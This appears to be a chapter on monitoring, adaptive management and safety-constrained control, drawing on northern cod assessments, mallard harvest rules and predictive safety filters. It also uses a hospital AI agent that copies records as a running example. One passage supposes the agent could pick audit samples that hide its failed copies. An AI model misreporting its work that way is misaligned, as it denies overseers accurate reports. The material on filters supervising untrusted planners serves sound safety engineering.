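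Baird, Bishop and Murphy (1991), in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, explain how the estimates went wrong. All three worked for the government department responsible, and Baird and Bishop had written the 1987 assessment. The assessors had two main indicators, commercial catch rates and a research survey, and the survey always indicated a smaller stock. They had no grounds for trusting one more than the other, so they usually chose a stock size midway between the two.

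In 1986 the survey found far more cod than in the two previous years. The assessors realised that the stock could not have grown that fast, but they had reasons to think the earlier surveys had been too low. The sea bottom had been unusually cold in 1984 and 1985, and some flatfish had become scarcer in the survey although few boats fished for them. The high 1986 figure therefore seemed believable. The 1987 assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes and the corresponding 1988 catch at about 290,000 tonnes, and Canada set a quota of 266,000 tonnes.

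By 1990 the assessors had concluded that the 1986 stock was only about 60% of their 1987 estimate. They still thought the 1984 and 1985 surveys were too low, but the 1986 survey was certainly too high. They also concluded that they had given too much weight to catch rates, which had more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet had become more efficient. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, questions this explanation and cautions that researchers had not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the data.

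The effect on fishing was large whatever caused the error. A quota meant to take 18% of the fish takes 30% if the true stock is 60% of the estimate. Revising the quota does not correct this if each new assessment contains the same error.

Delay made the problem worse. The autumn 1986 survey informed the spring 1987 assessment, which guided the 1988 catch. The assessors recognised the overestimate in autumn 1988 and confirmed it early in 1989, when they cut the calculated catch for that year to 125,000 tonnes. The 1989 quota of 235,000 tonnes only partly reflected this correction, and the assessors expected it to leave the stock about the same size at the end of the year.

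It was also hard to tell whether the cod stock was shrinking or only the estimate had been revised down. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, a report from an American ocean research programme, called the public's belief in a serious collapse in the mid to late 1980s "erroneous" and attributed the drop to a re-evaluation of the data. But Myers and Cadigan's later reconstruction suggests that the stock had been declining since about 1985. Between 1991 and 1992 the estimate of harvestable cod fell by 500,000 tonnes, and Canada closed the fishery. Oceans North's *Will northern cod's past also be its future?* (2019), written by a former employee of the fishing union, reports that 20,000 people lost their jobs.

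Researchers still dispute how much of the collapse was due to the environment. An early explanation was that an unusually cold winter in 1991 killed many of the fish. Myers and Cadigan found that the data seemed to support this only if they treated survey errors at different ages as independent. When they allowed for errors shared across ages, the apparent increase in natural deaths was no longer statistically significant, and fishing was intense enough to explain the collapse by itself. When they added the 1993 data, the estimated rise in natural deaths from 1991 onwards was significant, but they distrusted that result because the model fitted badly.

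In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997) tested another theory, that the cause was a shortage of young fish. They found no such shortage in six collapsed Canadian cod populations, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall reduction of 20%. Without that power calculation, finding no shortage would have been much weaker evidence against the theory.

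Regular and colleagues come closer to the environmental explanation. Their model, which also uses returns of tagged fish, estimates that natural deaths among cod aged five and over peaked in 1992–94, at a rate that would leave about 8% alive after a year even without fishing. They link part of the peak to a collapse of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, but accept that unreported catches may account for some of it. If someone catches a tagged cod illegally and never returns the tag, the model can count the death as natural, so the missing measurements limit what anyone can now say about the cause.

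Recent corrections have mostly made the stock look healthier. The 2024 assessment by Regular and colleagues put the spawning stock at 1.2 times the limit below which Canada considers it critically depleted. It found that even with no catch, the stock had less than an even chance of growing by 2027. A year later, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put the ratio at 2.0 and reported that the model tended to underestimate the spawning stock. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) raised the ratio to 2.3, after leaving out tagging data since 2020 to stop the model's estimates from shifting with each new year of data. The quota rose from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 (Sustainable Fisheries UW) to almost 60,000 in 2026 (VOCM, *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL*, 2026).

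In 2023 scientists also lowered the limit against which they judge the stock. This moved the 2021 stock from 52% of the limit to 116%, although the old and new models both estimated about 400,000 tonnes of spawning fish. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* argues that changes to the limit and to the estimates explain most of the apparent improvement. The department reports that the spawning stock did grow in 2025, after nine years without much change.

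### What to ask of a monitoring scheme

Anyone reviewing a plan that relies on feedback should find out how fast harm can build up and how long a measurement takes to change what happens next. That delay includes analysing the result and making a decision, which for northern cod took longer than the survey itself. If the hospital's AI agent copies 1,000 appointment records a minute and someone checks the copies once an hour, a fault could damage 60,000 records before anyone notices. If the checks cannot be more frequent, the agent can work in smaller batches and wait for each check to finish.

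The reviewer also needs to know how large a fault the check could miss. If a fault damages 1% of the records at random, inspecting 50 of them gives only a 39% chance of finding a damaged one. Inspecting about 300 raises the chance to 95%. A clean result from 50 records is therefore poor evidence that the copying has gone well. The plan should state how many records someone will inspect and what will happen if one is wrong.

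Finally, the people who choose the measurements may have a stake in the result. The fishing union FFAW-Unifor (2026) reports that its senior scientist and several fleet representatives attended the 2026 cod assessment. Their presence is not evidence of bias, and people who fish every week may notice things that an annual survey misses. But decisions such as which years of tagging data to exclude can affect the quota, so a reviewer should ask who makes them and whether anyone else can repeat the analysis with the data included. In the hospital, a staff member should draw the 300 records from the database herself, because an agent that selects them could leave out the ones it failed to copy.

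## Learning while managing

When their indicators disagreed, the northern cod assessors chose a middle value. Adaptive management has a stricter method for disagreements about how a system works. Managers keep several models and give each a weight. After each survey, they shift weight towards the models that best predicted the result.

### Weighting models by their record

Suppose biologists disagree about how hunting affects ducks. In the additive model, hunting deaths add to natural deaths, so hunting in autumn leaves fewer ducks in spring. In the compensatory model, the ducks that hunters miss face less competition for food and survive the winter better, which makes up for the loss. After a generous hunting season, the additive model predicts 7.0 million ducks and the compensatory model 8.0 million. Both predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8 million, to allow for weather and counting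 errors. The managers trust the models equally, so each starts with a weight of 0.5.

The spring survey finds 7.2 million ducks. The managers first calculate each model's likelihood, a measure of how well it predicted the count:

L = exp(−(count − prediction)² / (2 × 0.8²)).

This gives 0.9692 for the additive model and 0.6065 for the compensatory one. Under Bayes' rule, they then multiply each weight by the likelihood and rescale the results to add up to 1. The additive model's new weight is

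0.5 × 0.9692 / (0.5 × 0.9692 + 0.5 × 0.6065) ≈ 0.615,

or about 0.62.

Next the managers choose the season with the highest weighted average harvest. Suppose a liberal season would bring hunters 2.0 million ducks a year in the long run if the compensatory model is right, but only 0.8 million if the additive model is right, because the population would shrink. A restrictive season would bring 1.3 million either way. At equal weights the liberal season averages 1.4 million, so the managers choose it. With the new weights it averages 1.26 million, so they switch to the restrictive season. Fairly weak evidence is enough to change their decision, and no one has to declare which model is true.

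Learning is faster when the models' predictions are further apart. If the gap between the predictions is d and their standard deviation is σ, the logarithm of the odds on the correct model rises by an average of d²/(2σ²) a year. With a gap of 1 million ducks, as in this example, it takes about four years to raise the correct model's weight from 0.5 to 0.95. With a gap of 500,000 it takes 15 years, and with a gap of 200,000 it takes 94.

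The weights only rank the models against each other. A count of 5.0 million would raise the additive model's weight to 0.98, even though its prediction was 2.5 standard deviations too high. Managers who looked only at the weight would feel more certain when they should be looking for a third model. Williams also warns that managers may learn little from an adaptive programme if its models leave out the hypotheses that matter.

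### Mallard hunting since 1995

The United States has used this method to regulate duck hunting since 1995. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes the scheme for the 2025 season. Each year the agency picks one of a few permitted seasons, and states set their own hunting dates within it. Mallards make up a large share of the ducks that hunters shoot. In two of the country's four flyways, or migration routes, the agency bases its choice on the mallards that breed in the middle of the continent. The table lists the options for one of these, the Mississippi Flyway.

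| Season | Days | Ducks per hunter per day | Expected harvest of adult male mallards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0.9%, mostly in Canada |
| Restrictive | 30 | 3 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 | 6 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 | 6 | 11.1% |

In 2001 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service was weighting four models of these mallards. Each model assumed that hunting deaths were either additive or compensatory, and that density dependence (how sharply breeding success falls as the population grows) was either strong or weak. A computer found the hunting season that would give the largest total long-term harvest for every combination of mallard numbers and pond numbers, which matter because ducks breed better in wet years.

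The resulting policy is a table that a reviewer can read in full, which is rare. In the 2025 version, if there are 5 million ponds and the previous season was liberal, the season is closed at 4 million mallards or fewer, restrictive from 4.25 to 4.75 million, moderate at 5 million, and liberal at 5.25 million or more. The season goes from closed to liberal over a range of 1.25 million birds, and the standard error of the 2024 count was 250,000.

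The agency learned much less about hunting than about breeding. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2003) put 91% of the weight on weak density dependence and 58% on additive hunting deaths. In 2007, twelve years into the programme, the weights were 90% and 60%, and the agency called the evidence on hunting deaths equivocal. Its models were still close to evenly split on whether hunting deaths are additive, the question that matters most for setting a season.

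One reason is that every hunting season from 1998 to 2023 was liberal, so the agency has no experience of moderate or restrictive seasons as it now defines them. It predicts harvests for those seasons from prior estimates, which it rescales to match harvests in liberal ones.

The permitted seasons also differ too little for their effects to stand out in a count. Allowing for birds that hunters hit but don't retrieve, a moderate season would spare about 2% more adult males than a liberal one, and a restrictive season about 7% more. The population varies by about 9% a year for reasons outside the agency's model, and the survey adds error. Suppose the additive model predicts that the spring population will rise by the full 2% or 7%, and the compensatory model predicts no rise. By the formula above, raising the correct model's weight from 0.5 to 0.95 would take about a dozen restrictive seasons,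 or more than a hundred moderate ones.

A smaller change shows the limits of what the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service can learn from routine management. In 2002 the agency let liberal and moderate seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later, expecting this to raise the harvest rate by about 15%. The current estimate of the increase is about 4%, with a margin of error larger than the increase itself. The agency cautions that a reliable answer would need an experiment, with controls and with the extra weeks assigned at random.

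The agency has revised the scheme several times. In 2002 it corrected a bias in the models and adopted a new procedure for updating the weights (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Adaptive Harvest Management*, 2002). In 2003, at the request of the Flyway Councils, which represent state wildlife agencies, it ruled out closed seasons whenever there were at least 5.5 million mallards. In 2008 it stopped counting Alaskan birds in this population. Subtracting them from the limit would have lowered it to 5.25 million, but simulations suggested that closures would then become 70% more frequent. The agency chose 4.75 million, which kept the expected results about the same as before. This aim was reasonable, but it means the limit reflects how often people will accept a closure as well as how many ducks the population needs.

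The agency also moved its decision to the autumn before each season, so it now relies on the previous year's count. Its simulations predicted little loss from using the older count. When the pandemic stopped the surveys in 2020 and 2021, the agency used model predictions instead, and the standard error of the population estimate rose from 290,000 in 2019 to 770,000 in 2020.

The largest change came in 2022, when the agency replaced the four weighted models with a single model and began re-estimating its main quantities every year. This model combines the counts with returns of the numbered metal bands that biologists put on ducks' legs, which give more direct evidence about survival. Its 2024 estimates fall between the two old hypotheses. They imply that killing an extra 1% of adult males lowers their annual survival by about 0.5 percentage points. The loss would be nearly 0.8 points if these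 deaths were fully additive and zero if they were fully compensated. For females the estimated loss is about 0.3 points, with much more uncertainty. Reweighting the old models could not have produced these estimates directly, though a weighted average of them could have led to similar decisions.

The scheme has recently come closer to recommending something stricter than a liberal season. In 2025, survey crews found the breeding grounds parched, and Outdoor News (2025) reported that talk of restrictive seasons dominated until the total duck count came in almost unchanged. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reported that the 2026 mallard count was the lowest in 33 years. HuntingLife, a hunting blog, puts the count at 5.9 million, down 11% in a year. Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group, reports that scientists blame drought and wetland loss for the decline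 far more than hunting. According to HuntingLife, the latest annual harvest report still points to liberal seasons in all four flyways for 2027–28. That is consistent with the 2025 table, which allows a liberal season with even 5.5 million mallards if there are at least 4.25 million ponds. Another decline as large as 2026's, in a dry year, could end the long run of liberal seasons.

Legal approval has meanwhile shifted from individual seasons towards the decision rule. Until 2026, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had to publish at least four rulemaking documents a year before hunting could open, and it typically finished a week before the first day. Under the new process, it issues a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the decision rule requires a change (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2026). It still surveys the birds and decides on harvest levels annually. Fewer seasons will come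 up for separate comment, so the rule matters more to anyone who wants to object, although the agency considers the change purely administrative.

### Steering and probing

The agency has learned passively, by choosing each season for its expected harvest and updating its models with the results. In active learning, managers choose some actions partly to learn from the results. For example, the agency could have imposed a few restrictive seasons while ducks were plentiful to learn more about hunting.

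Control engineers had already studied this choice. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet engineer, introduced dual control, in which each action both steers a system and probes it. Take the system x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), where x and w are again the deviation and the disturbance, and b is the unknown strength of the action u. The controller's best estimate of b is 1, with variance v. The action that minimises the expected square of the next deviation is

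u = −x/(1 + v).

If b is known exactly, the controller corrects the whole deviation. It corrects half if v is 1 and a tenth if v is 9. But small actions reveal little about b, because the disturbance hides their effect, so a controller that acts cautiously because b is uncertain can leave it uncertain. Feldbaum's controller would sometimes act more strongly than the present deviation justifies, to gain information for later steps.

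Williams (2011), in *Passive and active adaptive management*, compares the two approaches on a wildlife refuge where managers draw down artificial ponds. This exposes mud where plants that feed waterbirds can grow. The approaches can differ in how much seed is lost and how fast managers learn. As an invented example, suppose the usual drawdown yields 10 tonnes of seed a year, while a longer one would yield 14 tonnes if one model of the plants is right and 4 if another is. The managers consider the two models equally likely.

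The longer drawdown averages 9 tonnes and the usual one 10, so a passive manager never tries the longer one. Both models predict the same 10 tonnes for the usual drawdown, so the manager never learns which model is right. An active manager tries the longer drawdown for one year, with an expected loss of 1 tonne, and then uses whichever method looks better. The table gives the ten-year results for different amounts of random variation and measurement error, which obscure the result of the trial.

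| Approach | Average weight on the correct model after a year | Expected ten-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.50 | 100 tonnes |
| Active, result exact | 1.00 | 117 tonnes |
| Active, standard deviation 5 tonnes | 0.78 | 110 tonnes |
| Active, standard deviation 20 tonnes | 0.53 | 100.3 tonnes |

An exact result makes up for the trial's losses within a year, but a result with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes takes eight further years to do so, so managers who expected to leave the refuge sooner would have no reason to run the trial. There is also no reason to run one if no likely result would change what managers do next, and the case for it is weaker if a failed trial could permanently damage the ponds.

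Passive learning stalls when the models agree about the action that looks best, but it isn't always slow. If the less favourable model predicted 8 tonnes from the longer drawdown instead of 4, the average prediction would be 11 tonnes, and the passive manager would try the longer drawdown because it looked better.

Managers can also limit the losses from a trial by running it on a small part of the system. On a refuge with ten similar ponds, they could try the longer drawdown in one and leave the others as controls, which cuts the expected loss to a tenth. The controls would also show whether a poor yield was due to a dry year. Williams and Brown (2013) point out in *Adaptive Management* that this has a political advantage as well, because stakeholders who disagree can each have their preferred method tried somewhere, whereas a single sequence of trials requires them to agree on every step.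 A hospital's AI agent could run a similar trial by moving 100 appointment records before the rest.

Probing can be worth no more than knowing which model is right. In the invented duck example, with the models weighted equally, that knowledge would raise the average harvest from 1.4 million ducks a year to 1.65 million. A programme of trials that reduced the harvest by more than the difference of 250,000 ducks a year could not be worthwhile.

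To find exactly how much to probe, a planner has to treat its own knowledge as part of the state of the system. Let x be the condition of the resource, w the weights on the models, and r the return from this year's action. The best achievable total satisfies

V(x, w) = max E[r + V(x′, w′)],

where the maximum is over the permitted actions, and x′ and w′ are next year's condition and weights. An active planner works out how each possible observation would change w′. A passive planner does the same calculation with the weights held at today's values, so information has no value in it.

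The calculation grows quickly. The published mallard table for 2025 has 546 cells, and the agency needs four versions of it, one for each hunting season it could have set the previous year. Adding the weights on four models in steps of 5% would multiply the number of entries by 1,771, to about 3.9 million, which a computer can handle. But if managers are unsure of ten quantities, the table becomes far too large, like the one for the plant with ten variables. Approximate methods, including reinforcement learning, can handle larger problems but do not usually guarantee the best policy. The duck agency avoids this problem by recalculating its table each year from the latest estimates.

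### The record in the field

Few programmes have got as far as the one for mallards. In 1997 Walters, one of the field's founders, reviewed 25 exercises he had taken part in to plan adaptive management of rivers and coasts. Seven had led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. Ten years later he counted more than 100 attempts worldwide, most of which had never reached the experimental stage.

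A search of the published literature returned 1,336 articles on adaptive management, but only 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data to support them.

In 2009, 187 papers on natural resources used the term "adaptive management". More than half of them recommended it, usually in passing, and another 29% used the term only in places such as the abstract or keywords. Only 15 reported carrying it out. On average, those 15 described fewer than five of the eight steps in the original method, and the steps they most often left out were involving outsiders and repeating the cycle. Nine reported success, one reported failure and five reported neither. None compared its results with what another approach would have achieved, so the nine successes show that managers were satisfied but not that learning improved the outcome.

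#### Why so few programmes learn

One explanation is that people have applied the method to unsuitable problems. Williams notes that its most visible applications are large, complex ones, such as the Glen Canyon Dam programme on the Colorado River, and expects many more opportunities at local scale. He also points out that most of the theory assumes a stable environment. If rainfall is declining, the relationships managers are trying to learn change while they collect the data. This problem is worse when a forest or a river takes a long time to respond.

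Others blame institutions. Walters traced most failures to a lack of money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead a programme. Williams and Brown add that many managers believe they already know what to do, or fear that admitting doubt would make them look incompetent. Managers who care mostly about near-term results also have little incentive to pay for knowledge that will help their successors.

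The legal scholars Ruhl and Fischman (2011) argue that much of what American agencies call adaptive management is a diluted version, "a/m-lite", that resembles improvised contingency planning more than planned learning. The 2009 papers support this view, since many used the term without describing any of the method. But loose use of the term can't explain the 25 exercises that Walters took part in, because he had helped to define the method.

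The institutional explanation fits those cases best, although none of the 15 papers that reported applying the method in 2009 named cost or stakeholders as a serious obstacle. This is weak evidence against the institutional explanation, because a project that ran out of money before it started would be unlikely to produce a paper. Unsuitable problems and weak institutions can also be hard to tell apart. An agency that abandons a 20-year experiment after five years may lack commitment, or it may have chosen a question too expensive for any agency to answer.

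Defenders reply that poor funding and quarrels between stakeholders hamper every kind of management, so critics should not count them against adaptive management in particular. Williams and Brown accept that it has relatively few success stories after 40 years, but offer four, including the duck programme and the harvest of horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay. They also say that other approaches may work better and cost less where monitoring is impossible or managers can't act on its results. This is a fair defence of the idea, but adaptive management needs more monitoring and patience than most alternatives, so poor funding may well harm it more.

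Simulations allow a direct comparison, and in them active learning is sometimes worth a lot and sometimes very little. It helps most when uncertainty is high and managers have time to use what they learn. These results depend on the models used, so field comparisons would be more convincing. Even the duck programme's history cannot provide one, because a fixed rule of liberal seasons every year would have produced the same seasons from 1998 to 2023. Any advantage of the programme's policy over that rule would have appeared only if mallard numbers had collapsed. Researchers can estimate that advantage only by simulation, as fisheries scientists do for pre-agreed catch rules.

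## Keeping within limits when forecasts fail

If a trial drawdown fails, a refuge manager loses some seed and can go back to the usual method next year. A manager who fishes a stock until it can no longer recover may learn just as much, but too late to use it. Replanning, monitoring and learning correct mistakes already made, so they help only while those mistakes can still be corrected. For simple systems, engineers can calculate which states still allow correction and design controllers that keep the system in those states.

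### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which permitted actions can still bring the system back within its limits and keep it there. Take the unstable system from the discussion of monitoring, but with a disturbance that has a known maximum size:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The disturbance w lies between −1 and 1, the state x should stay between −10 and 10, and the action u can only range from −5 to 5. When x is positive, the strongest correction is −5 and the worst disturbance is +1, so the next state is at most 1.2x − 4. This is lower than x only if x is below 20. From 15, the controller can return the state below 10 in four steps whatever the disturbances are, and from 19 it may need 13. Above 20, repeated worst-case disturbances push the state further from zero at every step, even with the strongest correction. The controller might still recover from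 21 if the disturbances are milder, but recovery can't be guaranteed.

The point of no return is (5 − 1)/(1.2 − 1) = 20, which is the action left over after countering the worst disturbance, divided by the fraction by which deviations grow each step. If the controller could apply only half as much action, the point of no return would be (2.5 − 1)/0.2 = 7.5, inside the limit of 10. A state of 9 would then be within the limit now but could break it three steps later, even with the strongest correction throughout. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which is no longer safe even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

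Engineers can find the recoverable set by working backwards. With the full action of 5, one step brings any state up to 11.7 back to 10 or less, two steps do the same for states up to 13.1, and three for states up to 14.2. The boundary approaches 20 as the number of steps grows. Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden use the same backward construction for systems without disturbances. The usual method relies on a grid of states, which becomes impractical for large systems, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. Engineers therefore often settle for a smaller set they can verify.

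### Tubes around a plan

If the controller carries out a fixed plan in this system, the error could reach 1 after one step, 2.2 after two, 9.9 after six and 12.9 after seven. Even a plan that aims for zero throughout therefore could not guarantee that the system stays within 10 at the seventh step.

Tube-based control adds a correction rule to the plan. The computer plans a nominal state z and a nominal action v for each step, as if there were no disturbances. The controller then applies

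u = v − 0.7(x − z).

The error e = x − z now follows e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + w(t). An error of 2 shrinks to 1, and the next disturbance can raise it by at most 1, back to 2. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) gives the general formula for this limit, which adds up the remaining effects of all past disturbances. Here the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

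The real state therefore stays within 2 of the nominal path, in a band called a tube. To keep x within 10, the computer must keep z within 8. Corrections may use up to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 of the available action, which leaves 3.6 for the nominal plan. The computer then plans as usual over a receding horizon, but under these tighter limits and with a terminal set that also respects them.

In *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, Raković and Mayne (2005) prove that a controller of this kind brings a linear system into a tube around its target and keeps it there. The planning problem is only slightly harder than the ordinary one. They also choose the correction rule to make the tube narrow. In the example, a gain of 1.2 would keep the error within 1 by cancelling each error in one step, so the nominal plan could use states up to 9 and actions up to 3.8.

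These figures assume exact measurements. If each reading could be wrong by up to 1, the gain of 0.7 would keep the error within 3.4 instead of 2. The nominal plan would then have to stay within 6.6 and limit its action to about 1.9.

The table shows what happens when engineers allow for larger disturbances, with exact readings and a gain of 0.7.

| Largest disturbance | Error stays within | Nominal state within | Nominal action within | Point of no return |
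|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2.2 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | No plan possible | 5 |

In the last row, corrections alone could require 5.6, more than the controller can apply. With a gain of 1.2, they would require at most 4.8, so a plan would exist. When a tube leaves no room for a plan, the task may be impossible, or the engineers may have chosen a poor correction rule.

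### Checking a planner nobody trusts

Tube-based control protects a plan that the engineers' own software has made. For decisions from a source that engineers cannot verify, such as a neural network or a human pilot, *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposes a predictive safety filter, a separate program that operates between the planner and the machine at each step.

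1. Measure the current state and receive the planner's proposed action.
2. Look for a backup plan that stays within the limits and ends in a terminal safe set, where a known rule can keep the system safe from then on. Among these plans, choose one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal.
3. Carry out that first action. If a backup plan can start with the proposal itself, the proposal passes unchanged.
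4. If no full-length backup plan exists, follow the rest of the last one found, replanning over the steps that remain. When it runs out, switch to the rule for the terminal safe set.

If the model is right, the rest of a valid plan stays valid, as in the standard stability proof. When the model is uncertain, the filter tightens the limits along the backup plan, much as tube-based control does.

The weaker controller, with actions up to 2.5, shows why the backup plan matters. Suppose x is 7 and the planner proposes doing nothing. The next state could be as high as 1.2 × 7 + 1 = 9.4, which is within the limit of 10, so the proposal would pass a check on the next state alone. But 9.4 is past the point of no return at 7.5, and the system could break the limit two steps later. A filter that requires a safe continuation would change the action from 0 to −1.9, the smallest correction that keeps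 the next state at 7.5 or below.

The filter needs the current state, the limits, a model with a bound on its errors, and a terminal safe set with its rule. It does not need the planner's goal or a description of how the planner works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying such a mechanism is therefore no harder when the planner is more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the planner. This is a large advantage for anyone supervising an AI system that its developers update often.

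Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter in simulation on a program learning to swing a pendulum upright, to 180 degrees, without passing 185. The safe set consisted of slow swings near the bottom, where the pendulum needs no control. The program succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of practice, without ever breaking the limit. It did break the limit when run without the filter. The filter intervened less as the model improved.

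Aircraft already carry systems based on a similar idea. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

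That system takes over completely at the last moment. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one, flown on a modified F-16, that intervenes gradually. It calculates where a preset backup manoeuvre would take the aircraft and blends more of that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands as the safety margin shrinks. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. But commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and five flights are far too few to demonstrate that. Confidence at that level has to come mainly from the mathematics, so it depends on whether the mathematical assumptions hold.

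### Filters that are themselves learned

For a machine with dozens of joints, engineers may have neither a usable model nor a safe set they can calculate. Some researchers therefore train a neural network to estimate which actions leave a safe way out, and use it to filter the machine's actions. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering a space reserved for people. Over 4,096 runs, the filter raised the share without an intrusion from 80.37% to 99.95%, cutting intrusions from 804 to 2. The robot kept 97% of its unfiltered task score. A simpler filter, based on a rough model of the robot's movement, could match this safety rate but kept at most 90% of the score.

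The results were less clear when something pushed the robot at the start of each run. The learned filter raised the safe share from 21.53% to 85.45%, partly because the robot learned to fall away from the reserved space. The simpler filter reached 84.52%, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The simpler filter also kept 94% of the task score, while the learned one kept 65%. Zhang and colleagues counted a fall as safe if the robot stayed out of the reserved space, so the safe share does not measure damage to the robot. They also demonstrated the controller on a real robot but did not collect safety statistics in those tests.

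*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports a test on a real car in which a learned filter slowed the car before a bend and changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees). When the driver failed to take a turn in one segment, the filter kept the car on the track.

In principle, safety need not reduce performance. Zhang and colleagues use a theorem from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) to show that a planner trained with a perfect filter can do as well as the best safe policy. A perfect filter blocks every action that leads out of the recoverable set and changes no others. Learned filters only approximate this. In the 2025 paper's experiments, a learned filter greatly reduced safety violations during training but had no formal guarantee.

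### Where the guarantees end

A disturbance larger than the assumed maximum can leave the filter with no valid backup plan, and therefore no action to apply. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a recovery mechanism. It calculates how far it must relax the limits for a plan to exist, then steers the system back to where the original filter works.

In the tube example, suppose a single jolt pushes the state to 15. This breaks the limit of 10 but is still short of 20, the point of no return, so full correction can bring the system back within its limit in four steps. A controller that stopped with an error message would miss this chance to recover. But if disturbances of 3 have become normal, the point of no return is now 10, and at 15 the controller can no longer guarantee a recovery. Choosing a sensible response therefore requires working out whether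 the jolt was a rare event or evidence that the assumed maximum disturbance was wrong.

An error in the model can do the same damage. If deviations in the example grow by 40% a step instead of 20%, the point of no return is at 4/0.4 = 10, half as far out as the engineers calculated. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter reduces this danger by keeping backup plans in regions where the data support the model. It keeps the system safe with a stated probability, which is only as reliable as the statistical assumptions behind it.

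Some limits are hard to write as constraints. A filter can keep a robot's hand out of a box drawn around a person, but Zhang and colleagues did not model how hard a collision would be or whether it would cause an injury. Schoellig and colleagues report early work on filters for "commonsense" limits in everyday settings, where avoiding collisions is not enough. In the hospital's database move, a filter could check that every appointment still has a date and a doctor, but a constraint against moving a frightened patient's appointment without explanation would be much harder to write.

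A filter can also meet every limit by preventing anything useful from happening, so a lack of collisions doesn't show that it works well. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car whose learned planner suggested routes to four parking spaces, with a wall blocking the routes it preferred. With two standard types of filter, the car never collided in 50 attempts, but it never parked either. In the illustrated example, it stopped near the wall. Jun and Joa's own filter, which uses all the suggested routes together, also prevented collisions in every attempt. The car parked 48 times when the filter planned one second ahead, and all 50 times when it planned two seconds ahead. However, the filter does not guarantee that a safe plan will always exist at the next step.

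Designers can avoid some of this paralysis by using soft limits, which the planner may break at a penalty. Schoellig and colleagues note that, for a well-behaved class of problems, a large enough penalty makes the planner break a limit only when no available plan can meet it. With a smaller penalty, the planner may break limits it could have met, so a reviewer needs to know how large the penalty is.

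### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

A safety filter forbids the planner from crossing the point of no return. Economists have instead tried to estimate the loss from crossing it. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision maker who expects to learn more should place extra value on options that keep an irreversible choice open. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value.

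Suppose a dam would bring in 4 million dollars in its first decade. After that, it would bring in another 20 million if the valley it floods turns out to be ordinary, or lose 10 million if the valley contains something more valuable. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the dam is permanent. Building now is worth 4 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 9 million on average. A planner who ignores the possibility of learning would value a ten-year delay at only 5 million, because they would count only the lost income from the first decade.

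If studies during that decade will show what the valley contains, however, the planner can wait and build only if the valley is ordinary. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 million, which is more than building now is worth. The quasi-option value is 5 million, the amount by which the chance to learn raises the value of waiting. It does not depend on any dislike of risk, since the planner in the example cares only about averages.

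The argument for waiting holds only if the information will arrive without anyone taking the irreversible step. On the refuge, only a trial could provide that information, so a small, reversible trial is better than either waiting or committing every pond.

Delay can cause irreversible losses too. If the dam also prevented floods, bringing in 6 million in its first decade instead of 4 million, building now would be worth 11 million and waiting would still be worth 10 million. If instead the original dam had a one-in-five chance of losing its site during the delay, waiting would be worth 8 million, less than the 9 million from building now. In the earlier example of a fish stock declining by 10% a year, managers who waited for six surveys before acting would lose 41% of the stock.

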